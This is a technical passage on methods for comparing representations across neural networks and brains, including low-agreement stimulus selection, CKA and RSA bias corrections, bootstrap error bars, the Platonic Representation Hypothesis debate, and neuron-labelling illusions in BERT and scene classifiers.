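Noise-like images and synthetic sounds are unlike anything a system normally encounters. *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (Hosseini, Casto and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by selecting natural sentences on which seven language models disagreed. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ ways to choose the 200 sentences it needed from a pool of 8,409, too many for any computer to check. A swapping search starts with one set, exchanges a sentence for another from the pool, keeps the exchange if the models' agreement falls, and repeats. Keeping the exchanges that raise agreement produces a high-agreement set instead.

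The researchers scanned eight people to record brain responses to the low-agreement sentences. None of the seven models predicted these responses well. They predicted responses better for sentences on which they agreed. The team also ran a similar experiment with images and vision models, which also matched the brain better on high-agreement inputs.

Part of this result is expected, because models that disagree strongly can't all predict the brain response well. In the extreme case where seven models make uncorrelated predictions, the squares of their correlations with the response sum to at most 1. Their average square is then at most 1/7, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38. One model could still do very well, so it is more informative that none stood out. Noise could produce the same pattern if the unusual sentences evoked less consistent responses, so this kind of comparison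 needs a separate noise ceiling for each set of sentences.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that successful networks and brains have converged on the same representations. On this reading, whatever is peculiar to one model is also not shared by the brain. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) supports this for vision. Among 162 models, those that shared more dimensions with other models also predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques more accurately (r = 0.74). The metamer results also support this view, since the metamers that other networks failed to recognise were mostly those that people failed to recognise.

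If ordinary sentences mostly test what the seven models have in common, a high average score on them hides the cases where the models disagree and is little evidence that any particular model is right. A researcher who wanted to know whether one of the models had the same concepts as a person would learn more from the low-agreement set, where all seven did badly.

These readings are compatible, since models can share a core of features while ordinary test sets hide the features outside it. They differ on whether the brain ever has any of the features that models don't share. Skrill and colleagues used sounds on which two models disagreed, and one model did clearly better. But that model was adversarially trained, and Feather and colleagues found that such training removes peculiarities, so even this result may favour a shared core. The question was still open when CCN (2025) brought proponents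 and critics together to ask whether features that networks do not share are necessarily misaligned with the brain. The answer also matters for generalisation, because a universal core would be a reason to expect results to extend to untested inputs.

### Agreement on a single input

Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, object that the same sentence can appear consistent or divergent depending on the other sentences in the set, so a label such as "low-agreement" does not describe the sentence alone.

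Systems R and M, for example, give the same distances from the photograph of the dog to those of the cat, car and cup, so they appear to agree perfectly on the dog. When the dog is instead compared with a frog, a fur coat and a cup, they agree only on its distance to the cup, although neither system's response to the dog has changed.

If the models classify their inputs, a simple score avoids this dependence. Cheung and colleagues count how many models give each label to an image. If n models respond and T_j of them choose label j, the agreement on that image is

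$$p=\frac{\sum_j T_j^2-n}{n(n-1)}$$

An image's agreement score is the probability that two models picked at random give it the same label. If six of ten models answer "dog" and four answer "cat", the score is (36 + 16 − 10)/90, or 0.47. Cheung and colleagues collected 1,355 vision models and used this score to find the 1,000 images with the lowest agreement in each of two large test sets. Agreement was lower on these images than on the full sets among both weak and strong models. The score compares only the final labels, so it would not detect differences between the representations of two networks that give the same label.

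Saha and colleagues compare the representations themselves. They first record every model's activations for a set of training inputs, and then rotate or reflect each model's representations so that they lie as close as possible to the average across models. Repeating these steps gives each model a fixed transformation into a shared space. For a new input j, they apply the transformations and compute

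$$S_j=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{p\neq q}\mathrm{sim}(y_{pj},y_{qj})$$

where N is the number of models, y_pj is model p's transformed representation of the input, and sim is the cosine of the angle between two representations. The score does not change when the researcher adds or removes other test inputs.

Saha and colleagues have removed the influence of the test set, but the score still depends on the training inputs. Suppose we centre the activations of R and M and align the two systems on a frog, a fish, a fur coat and a fur hat. R and M respond in opposite ways to all four, so the best alignment reverses the sign of one system. They would then appear to agree perfectly about the frog and to disagree about the dog. Aligning them on the original four photographs would give the opposite result.

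Their scores were otherwise quite stable. Transformers tended to disagree with one another on the same images as convolutional networks did, and large models disagreed on the same images as small ones. Scores from untrained networks were mostly unrelated to those from trained ones, so the pattern comes largely from learning.

Low-agreement photographs tended to be cluttered, ambiguous or atypical of their category, and models also disagreed more about their labels. But agreement had no significant relation to how easily people could remember, name or recognise an image. Among sentences, agreement was lowest for technical and biomedical statements, fragments, and text that seemed to come from web pages written for search engines. The best predictor of agreement was how probable a sentence was given the usual patterns of language, although the relation was weak (a partial correlation of 0.19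 between agreement and log-probability). Sentences that were hard to picture or said little about people's mental states also tended to have lower agreement.

If the sentences in a low-agreement set are mostly odd fragments and jargon, models may predict brain responses to them poorly because of those features rather than because the models disagree. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to match the high- and low-agreement sentences on probability and subject matter.

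Saha and colleagues also applied their method to the brain recordings of four people who had viewed the same photographs. The photographs on which these brains agreed were largely different from those on which the networks agreed, so agreement among networks is a poor guide to agreement among people. This does not refute Hosseini and colleagues, who tested how well models predict brains, not whether brains agree with each other.

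### Equivalent codes with different matrices

A search for low agreement can also find differences that have no consequences. The example from Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth uses four neurons. Each input is a direction on a circle, and the neurons' preferred directions are 90° apart, starting from an arbitrary offset φ. A neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or 0 if that cosine is negative.

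Take four inputs at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. If φ is 0°, each input activates exactly one neuron, with a value of 1. If φ is 45°, each input activates two neurons, with values of about 0.71, and shares one of them with each neighbouring input. Multiplying the activations for two inputs neuron by neuron and adding the products gives their similarity:

| | φ = 0° | φ = 15° | φ = 30° | φ = 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
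| An input with itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbouring inputs | 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| Opposite inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entries for neighbouring inputs equal sin φ cos φ, so they range from 0 to 0.5. Linear CKA between the two extreme codes is 2/√6, or about 0.82.

Yet the codes contain the same information. Neurons 1 and 3 have opposite preferred directions, so subtracting one's activation from the other's gives the input's exact position along their common axis. Neurons 2 and 4 give its position along the perpendicular axis. The two positions identify the input perfectly for any φ, as long as the readout takes φ into account.

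The result also depends on the choice of measure. RSA on these four inputs would give a score of 1 for any two offsets strictly between 0° and 90°, because neighbouring inputs are always closer together than opposite ones. At 0° all the distances are equal, so the correlation is undefined. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that the choice of test inputs can hide or exaggerate the effect.

The codes are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike. If a system had to respond quickly to vertical lines and could ignore the rest, the offset could matter. The effect also shrinks as neurons are added. For neurons that each respond to half the circle, the range is (2/n) tan(π/n) when n is a multiple of four, which gives 0.5 for four neurons and 0.10 for eight. However, training can undo the benefit of extra neurons. In one simulation, 15 neurons gradually lined up along four directions,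 and in another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four.

To test whether the effect also occurs in networks that learn from images, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated copies of a handwritten Japanese character. The further apart two networks' offsets were, the lower their CKA (r = −0.91), but the offset was almost unrelated to how accurately a network reproduced the image (r = 0.03). A researcher who selected networks or inputs by CKA alone could mistake these arbitrary offsets for different concepts.

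Controversial images are less prone to this error because two models must give different answers to them. When a search uses similarity matrices instead, the researcher should check whether the difference also affects what the systems can do, for example by training a separate readout for each system and comparing their errors.

### Whether differences exist and how common they are

A probe set selected for disagreement can show that two models differ, but its score doesn't measure how often they differ. Suppose two models disagree about 1% of a pool of 100,000 photographs. A successful search for 200 disagreements returns 200 photographs on which the models disagree. They would also disagree about all 200 selected photographs if they disagreed about 0.2% of the pool or about 20%.

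Estimating how often models disagree requires a random sample. If models disagree on 1% of photographs, a researcher who draws 2,000 at random should expect about 20 disagreements, which would place the rate between roughly 0.6% and 1.4%. If the models take little compute to run, the researcher can instead measure agreement on the entire pool and report the full range of scores. Images synthesised from noise are not drawn from a pool, so there is no rate to estimate.

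The 200 low-agreement sentences of Hosseini and colleagues make up 2.4% of their pool. So even though the models failed on these sentences, they could still make good predictions for most of the others, and the population claim could still be true. A single clear difference in concepts would still refute the same-concept claim, no matter how long it took to find.

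## Measuring uncertainty over inputs and repeating the comparison on other datasets

To support the population claim, a researcher has to estimate how much the score depends on which inputs happened to be sampled. An error bar gives this estimate for new inputs of the same kind. To learn about other kinds of input, the researcher has to repeat the comparison on other datasets.

### Why the error bar has to include the inputs

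A simple way to compare two models of the brain is to compute both models' RSA scores for each participant and run a t-test on the differences, which checks whether the average difference is large relative to its variation across participants. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, point out that this test accounts only for the choice of participants, so its result applies to new people viewing the same images but not to new images.

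Adding participants makes this problem worse. Suppose two models predict brain activity equally well over a pool of 1,000 images, but a study uses only 30 of them, and one model happens to do better on those 30. Each new participant who views the same 30 images adds evidence of that advantage, so the test becomes more likely to find a difference that doesn't exist in the pool. The published version of *Statistical inference on representational geometries* simulates this situation. Tests that ignored the choice of inputs should have produced false positives 5% of the time, but the rate grew with the number of simulated participants and reached 60% with 40 of them.

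The simple test is enough when a claim covers only the inputs tested. Schütt and colleagues mention a study of how the brain represents finger movements, which included all five fingers and so had no others to generalise to.

### The two-factor bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between repeated experiments by drawing new samples from the existing data. It draws with replacement, so some items appear several times in a sample and others not at all. Variation across participants is easier to estimate, because each participant has a score and the researcher can compute the variance of those scores directly. This doesn't work for inputs, because every distance involves two inputs and so a single input has no RSA score.

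To generalise to new participants and new inputs at once, the researcher resamples both:

1. Draw as many participants as the study had, at random and with replacement.
2. Draw as many inputs as the study had, in the same way.
3. Rebuild all the dissimilarity matrices from the drawn inputs, but leave out the distance between an input and its own copy, just as RSA leaves out the diagonal.
4. Compute each model's score and the difference between the models.
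5. Repeat these steps, for example 1,000 times, and compute the variance of the results.
6. Run the whole procedure twice more, resampling only the participants and then only the inputs.

The last step is necessary because the variance from step 5 is too large. In a real repetition of the experiment, the variance would have three parts:

$$\sigma^2=\sigma^2_{\text{part}}+\sigma^2_{\text{input}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$$

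The first two come from the choice of participants and the choice of inputs. The third comes from measurement noise and from anything peculiar to one participant's response to one input. Resampling the participants also reshuffles this noise, and so does resampling the inputs. Each of the one-factor bootstraps therefore contains the noise once, while the two-factor bootstrap contains it three times. Schütt and colleagues cancel the surplus by combining the three variances:

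$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{corrected}}=2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{part}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{input}}\right)-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

Here the hats mark the variances that the three bootstraps produce. Suppose the true parts are 1 for participants, 4 for inputs and 2 for noise, in units of 0.0001:

| Resampled | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Participants only | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.017 |
| Inputs only | 4 + 2 = 6 | 0.024 |
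| Both, uncorrected | 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11 | 0.033 |
| Both, corrected | 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7 | 0.026 |

If one model leads another by 0.05, the lead is 2.9 standard errors when we account only for variation across participants, but 1.9 when we correctly include variation across images too. With 20 participants, the threshold for significance in a t-test is about 2.1, so the lead is significant when generalizing to new people who view the same images, but not to new people who view new images.

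The formula is an approximation for large samples, and the exact version multiplies the terms by factors such as N/(N − 1), where N is the number of participants or inputs. Schütt and colleagues also keep the estimate from falling below the larger of the two one-factor variances or rising above the uncorrected estimate. In simulations where they knew the true variance, the corrected estimate was accurate with at least about 20 participants and 40 inputs. In tests on resampled recordings from mouse visual cortex, it was also accurate with 40 or more images, and slightly conservative with fewer.

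Researchers can also use the three parts to decide what to collect more of. In the example, doubling the number of images would cut the variance from 7 to roughly 4, and doubling the number of participants would cut it only to about 5.5. A comparison of two artificial networks has no participants and usually no measurement noise, so resampling the inputs is enough.

The bootstrap cannot draw an input that the probe set lacks. System R responds to life and system M responds to fur, but their matrices are identical on the dog, cat, car and cup. Every resample that contains any variation therefore gives a score of 1, and the error bar has zero width. A narrow error bar does not rule out a confound. It also does not put a limit on rare disagreements, which requires a different calculation.

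### Chance agreement in CKA

An error bar shows how much a score varies, but the score can also be too high on average. Linear CKA has this bias when there are few inputs relative to the dimensions of the representations. With only two inputs, CKA is 1 for any two systems that each represent the inputs differently. Centring makes the two representations within each system exact opposites, so both systems produce the same pattern of similarities regardless of which features of the inputs they respond to.

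We can measure this effect by shuffling the inputs of one system, which pairs its response to the dog with the other system's response to, say, the cup. Any agreement that remains is due to chance. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its average over all shuffles as

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{n-1},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}K)^2}{\lVert K\rVert_F^2}$$

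where n is the number of inputs, K is a system's table of similarities after centring, and tr K is the sum of its diagonal. PR, the participation ratio, measures how many directions the activations vary in. If they vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in others, PR is 50. Two unrelated layers of this kind would have an average CKA of 0.5 on 101 inputs and 0.05 on 1,001.

R and M each vary in one direction, so their chance level on four photographs is 1/3. We can check this by counting the ways to split four photographs into two pairs. There are three, and a shuffle is equally likely to produce each. One split matches R's and gives a CKA of 1, while the other two give 0. A shuffle would therefore produce the perfect score in the original example one time in three.

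The bias comes from the diagonal of the similarity tables, where each input meets itself. Every system finds an input similar to itself, so the diagonals agree even when nothing else does. Debiased CKA removes them. It replaces the numerator of CKA, and the matching terms in the denominator, with

$$H(K,L)=\sum_{i\neq j}K_{ij}L_{ij}+\frac{k\,l}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i k_i l_i$$

and the score is H(K, L) divided by the square root of H(K, K) × H(L, L). K and L are the two systems' tables, kᵢ and lᵢ are the sums of their rows without the diagonal entry, and k and l are the totals of those sums. The last two terms adjust the centring for the missing diagonal. The three possible scores for the four photographs become 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which average to 0. As with RSA, unrelated features can now have a negative score in a small crossed set. Individual scores also still scatter around 0,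 with a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))). That is 0.71 for four inputs and 0.014 for 100.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score for the true pairing of inputs.
2. Shuffle one system's inputs and compute the score again, 200 times in their experiments.
3. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st as the threshold τ, so that about 5% of the scores lie above it.
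4. Rescale the true score s with the formula below.

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and a score below the threshold becomes 0. The method also corrects for inflation from searching across layers. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, which makes a high score more likely. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers and take the highest score from each shuffle, so the threshold accounts for the search.

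On the four photographs, the calibration correctly discounts the perfect agreement between R and M. But on ten furry animals and ten hairless objects, only one shuffle in 92,378 would reproduce R's grouping, so the calibrated score would be 1 again. This happens because shuffling tests whether two systems are related at all, and fur and life are related in that set.

### Sixty-four models on twenty-three datasets

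An error bar and a corrected score can support a sound claim about other photographs like the ones tested, but that claim may not hold for medical scans or pictures of aircraft. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) examined how far such results carry over, using 64 vision models and 23 datasets. For each dataset, they computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models, then correlated these scores between pairs of datasets. A high correlation means that models which are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on the other.

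Averaged over all 253 pairs of datasets, the correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Ciernik and colleagues describe the ordering as "largely consistent" across datasets, yet their conclusion states that similarities "rarely transfer from one dataset to another". These statements are compatible because a correlation ignores any shift that affects all scores alike. A made-up example with three models shows how:

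| Pair of models | CKA on dataset 1 | CKA on dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A and C | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The correlation between the columns is 1, even though every score is 0.3 lower on dataset 2. Someone who tested only dataset 1 could correctly predict that A is closer to B than to C on dataset 2, but would be wrong to expect a CKA of 0.9.

The real ordering was also less stable than in this example. A correlation of 0.756 means the scores on one dataset account for about 57% of the variation in the scores on another (0.756² ≈ 0.57). Pairs with a very high or very low average CKA changed little between datasets, while those in the middle changed most. So if one pair of models is much more similar than another pair on one dataset, it is likely to be more similar on another dataset too, but a small difference may reverse.

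The way the models were trained most affected how consistent their similarities were across datasets. Supervised models learn from category labels, image-text models learn to match pictures with captions, and self-supervised models learn from images alone, for example by filling in hidden parts. Similarities among self-supervised models were the most consistent, and those between image-text models and supervised models were the least. Architecture mattered little, and model size somewhat more.

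Ciernik and colleagues suggest that training on labels or captions tunes a model's features to particular categories, and that these features behave unpredictably on images that contain none of those categories. They also suggest that the result could arise because they took self-supervised models' representations from a layer that may be further from the final task, or because self-supervised tasks differ more from each other than the other kinds of task do. The models also differ in more than their training objectives. For example, only image-text models were trained on the largest image collections, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

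Results on aircraft photographs and on two medical datasets, one of retinal scans and one of tissue samples, correlated weakly with results on almost all the other datasets. A researcher who plans to use a model on medical images should therefore repeat the comparison on medical images of the same type, even if the model has already passed tests on several collections of everyday photographs.

### The evidence for one shared representation

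These problems of sample size and dataset choice are central to a debate about whether AI models are coming to represent the world in the same way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, regardless of their design or whether they learn from text or images. If the hypothesis is true, it would support the hope that an advanced model's concepts resemble those of other models, and perhaps ours.

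Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured agreement with the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each picture, they found the k other pictures that the vision model places closest to it and the k other captions that the language model places closest to its caption. The score is the fraction of neighbours that the two sets share, so three matches with k = 10 give a score of 0.3. The researchers averaged this over all pictures and reported the result for the best-matching pair of layers. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models.

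The overlap is low in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA on the same 1,024 pairs. Chance would give about 0.01, so the models clearly have something in common, but on average they share only one or two of ten neighbours.

Gröger and colleagues recalculated the evidence for 204 pairs of vision and language models. The 1,024 inputs were few for layers with up to eight dimensions per input. Before calibration, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. After calibration, the correlation was 0.45, and the researchers found no systematic increase in CKA with model size. The neighbour score's correlation with capability was near 0.85 both before and after calibration. The score's chance level is k/(n − 1) regardless of layer width,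 so wider models gain no advantage.

Gröger and colleagues concluded from this that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement of inputs. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Shi and colleagues object that calibrating the best of many layer pairs can hide a real trend. The pair with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, and it may not be the pair that agrees best. Suppose the highest CKA rises from 0.40 for a small model to 0.50 for a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.40 because one layer of the large model varies in many more directions. The calibrated score then falls from 0.25 to 0.17. If the layers that agree best have a threshold of 0.20 in both models, calibrating them alone would show a rise from 0.25 to 0.38.

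In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibrating the maximum changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They conclude that whether the overall arrangement converges remains an open question, which seems right. A researcher can avoid the problem by fixing the layers before looking at the scores or by using debiased CKA, whose chance level is 0 for every layer.

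### Larger evaluation sets

Koepke and colleagues kept k = 10 and the original 1,024 queries, but drew neighbours from a much larger set. With 15 million pictures and captions, the overlap between DINOv2's and OpenLLaMA's neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

They explain the fall using the example of a car picture. In a small set, both models may choose the only other car because nothing closer is available. In a large set, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model can find a caption that names the same model of car. Both choices are reasonable, but they are no longer the same. On this view, the original test showed that the models agree on broad categories but gave little evidence about finer distinctions.

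On one million pairs with k = 10, stronger language models also no longer agreed more with DINOv2. When Koepke and colleagues increased k to 1% of the inputs, about the same proportion as the original ten neighbours out of 1,024, both the overlap and the trend with capability returned to roughly what they had been.

In their reply, published in October 2026, Shi and colleagues trace the fall at least partly to the fixed number of neighbours, k. The nearest ten of 1,024 inputs are the closest 1%, but the nearest ten of 15 million are the closest 0.00007%. To cover the same share of the larger set, k would have to be 150,000. The score changes when an input that is among the k nearest in one model is not among the k nearest in the other. As the set grows, the boundary around these neighbours moves inwards, so smaller differences between the models can push an input across it. The two scores,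 0.135 and 0.008, therefore measure different things about the same pair of models.

This explains why the score can fall, but a fixed k doesn't force it to collapse. Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models of different sizes, and their overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. So models of the same kind pass a fine-grained test that a vision model and a language model fail. The reply doesn't dispute this difference, and its theory allows for it: some pairs of models should keep their overlap as the set grows, and others should lose it. The disagreement is mostly over what counts as convergence. Both sets of results support the claim that the models sort the world into the same broad categories, but the evidence that vision and language models arrive at the same representation, which would require them to agree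 on fine distinctions too, is poor.

A separate test on ImageNet photographs with long descriptions gave a similar result. Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models agreed 83% to 92% as much as vision models agreed with each other when measured with CKA, but only 51% to 58% as much when measured with RSA. CKA gives most weight to the few directions in which representations vary most, while RSA depends on the full ordering of distances. Longer descriptions increased the agreement between vision and language models at first, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions was not the only reason they agreed less than vision models did with each other.

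Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend held for newer language models. When they measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, agreement with DINOv2 levelled off, and the old trend line predicted it worse than a simple average would have. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to predicting text.

Another proposal separates which inputs are related from how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) links the inputs in each model with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects them all. More capable models shared more of these links, even after calibration, but the trend flattened as the comparison required closer matches in link length. The paper concludes that models converge on relations between inputs across the whole set, and not only among near neighbours.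 The evidence for convergence beyond near neighbours is weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the models shared, so the new measure mostly repeats the older nearest-neighbour measure with k = 1.

The type of input matters as well as the number. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) compared language models with models designed to represent text as lists of numbers, using common English words as inputs. The models agreed more on frequent words than on rarer ones. The results were consistent with noise in a word's representation being inversely proportional to the square root of the word's frequency, so a word 100 times as common would have a tenth of the noise. Two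 models could therefore appear to converge only because the comparison used more common words.

### Agreement on the question but not on the answer

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They gave 16 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations, and based their main comparisons on 14 of the models. They recorded the activations at the last word or word fragment of each problem. They divided each model's layers at the point where a detector could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

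Usama and Chang conclude that models encode problems in similar ways but reason about them differently. The drop in similarity in late layers fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it. The study took all its activations from the end of the question, before the model had written any of its answer, so it did not observe the steps of a written solution. The low similarity could also reflect different ways of preparing the next word. The same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another analysis, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 unless the two calculations selected or averaged the layers differently.

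The choice of problems also affected the score. CKA was 0.897 on hard problems, which at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on easy ones, which at least ten solved. If models converged because they were getting closer to the truth, we would expect CKA to be higher on easy problems. Mathematics did show that pattern, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, but they had no independent test of this.

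They used ordinary CKA on only about 200 problems per group, so chance agreement may have raised both scores. It is less likely to explain the difference between them, because the groups were of similar size and a nearest-neighbour score, which has a chance level of only about 0.025 here, was also higher for the hard problems (0.645 against 0.584). The score of 0.912 for the problems that every model solved is uninformative, because there were only five such problems, and with five inputs the chance level of CKA is at least 0.25 and can be as high as 1.

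Usama and Chang also tested whether the models use the information they share. They trained a detector on one model's activations to predict which problems that model would solve, and applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome, which would be right 62.9% of the time. When they removed the information the detector relied on, between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' answers changed, depending on the procedure. The models may therefore share some information about whether they will succeed but make little use of it.

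The study's most useful result may be that models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the same designs after training. Usama and Chang attribute the high score before training to the models' shared architecture, though chance agreement may also contribute. Networks that have learned nothing can score almost as high as the 0.875 that trained models reached in their earlier layers. A researcher who wants to know what two models have learned in common should therefore run untrained copies of both on the same inputs and report that score next to the main result.

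## Naming neurons and training detectors from labelled inputs

The worked example with four photographs showed that a researcher who names a neuron or trains a detector can conclude that a system represents "alive" when it responds only to fur. The same mistake occurs with real networks and much larger probe sets.

### A neuron with a different meaning on each dataset

A well-known case comes from BERT, an early language model from Google. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and recorded the 768 activations of its final layer for each one. They judged a neuron by the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most strongly. For neuron 221, the pattern in these sentences depended on the collection:

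| Collection | Sentences | What the strongest sentences had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages used for question answering | 58,645 | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes something out of a bag or pocket |

Someone who had only the Quora questions would have called it a "song meaning" neuron and had no reason to doubt the name.

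Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the sentences with the strongest activations or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random sets. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions, produced patterns just as often (82%), so a convincing pattern is not evidence that a neuron is special.

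Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion by distinguishing three ways in which BERT may represent a concept:

- A *global* concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences that involve the concept.
- A *dataset-level* concept has a direction that works only in the region where one collection's sentences lie.
- A *local* concept has no direction. Sentences about it simply lie close together.

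The four collections occupy largely separate regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier could predict a sentence's collection from its activations. Within each region, BERT places similar sentences near each other. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours, and they resemble each other whether or not the direction encodes what they share.

To look for global directions, the researchers sorted each collection's sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. They recorded a trend if the word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.6% showed a trend in the same direction in all four collections. That is still more than the roughly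 0.06% expected if the collections were unrelated, so BERT does have some global directions. But only about 6% of the trends found in one collection hold in all four.

### Looking beyond the strongest activations

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, think the illusion also arose because the researchers looked only at the sentences that activated a neuron most. They illustrate the problem with six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that activates only for the first three. The right name for this neuron is "pet". One way to score a name is by the share of activating images that fit it. The other is by overlap, which is the number of images that both fit the name and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

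| Name | Share of activating images that fit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 |

The first score does not distinguish "pet" from "animal" because it leaves out the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. A researcher who reads only the strongest examples cannot distinguish them either.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two general tests. They took the correct labels for a neuron and either deleted half at random or doubled their number by adding random ones. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Of the 18 scores they tested, five passed, including the overlap and the ordinary correlation between activations and labels. The share of activating images that fit a name never fell when they added labels. A common compromise, which combines the strongest examples with an equal number of random ones, also failed.

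Their advice is sound, but it can explain only part of what happened with BERT. They offer it as a belief and did not rerun the BERT experiment. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted words in every sentence, from the weakest activation to the strongest, and most trends still did not carry over from one collection to another. Some of those failures must be noise, since a trend requires five groups to fall in exactly the right order, but the results still depended on the collection. A better score also cannot make up for missing images. If the probe set had contained only the two dogs and the cat, "pet" and "animal" would have had identical labels, and each of the 18 scores would have been the same for both.

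### One scene classifier and two labelled image sets

Overlap scores passed both tests, but the neuron names based on them also change with the images. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They named its neurons once using ADE20k (19,733 images) and again using Pascal (10,103 images). People had marked and labelled the objects in both image sets. The method names a neuron after the concept whose marked regions overlap most with the regions that activate it, as long as the overlap is at least 0.04.

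Of 123 neurons named using both ADE20k and Pascal, 60 received very different names according to the main text, or 69 according to the appendix. Some names barely changed, such as neuron 9's, which went from "plant" with ADE20k to "potted plant" with Pascal. But neuron 384 went from "washer" to "bicycle", neuron 257 from "tent" to "bus", and neuron 239 from "pool table" to "horse". Neuron 257's overlap with "tent" was only just above the threshold (0.042), and its overlap with "bus" was much higher (0.279).

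Neuron 239 may respond to both pool tables and horses, with each image set revealing only one of the two. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this and found that only 7 of the 69 neurons reached the 0.04 threshold for both names. But a neuron that responds to several concepts will have a low overlap with any rare one. Suppose a neuron activates for 100 regions of equal size, including all three of the pool tables in the image set. Its overlap with "pool table" is 3/100, or 0.03, which is below the threshold even though the neuron detects every pool table. More of the 69 neurons may therefore respond to several concepts than the check suggests.

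The two sets also gave different explanations of the network's decisions. With ADE20k, the objects that best predicted the answer "hockey arena" were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard. With Pascal, they were a plaything and a road. Differences between the images help explain this. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, whereas ADE20k's show the whole room.

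Ramaswamy and colleagues then trained detectors for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two sets combined. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random image with the concept than to a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The detectors averaged 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, so both sets generally produced good detectors.

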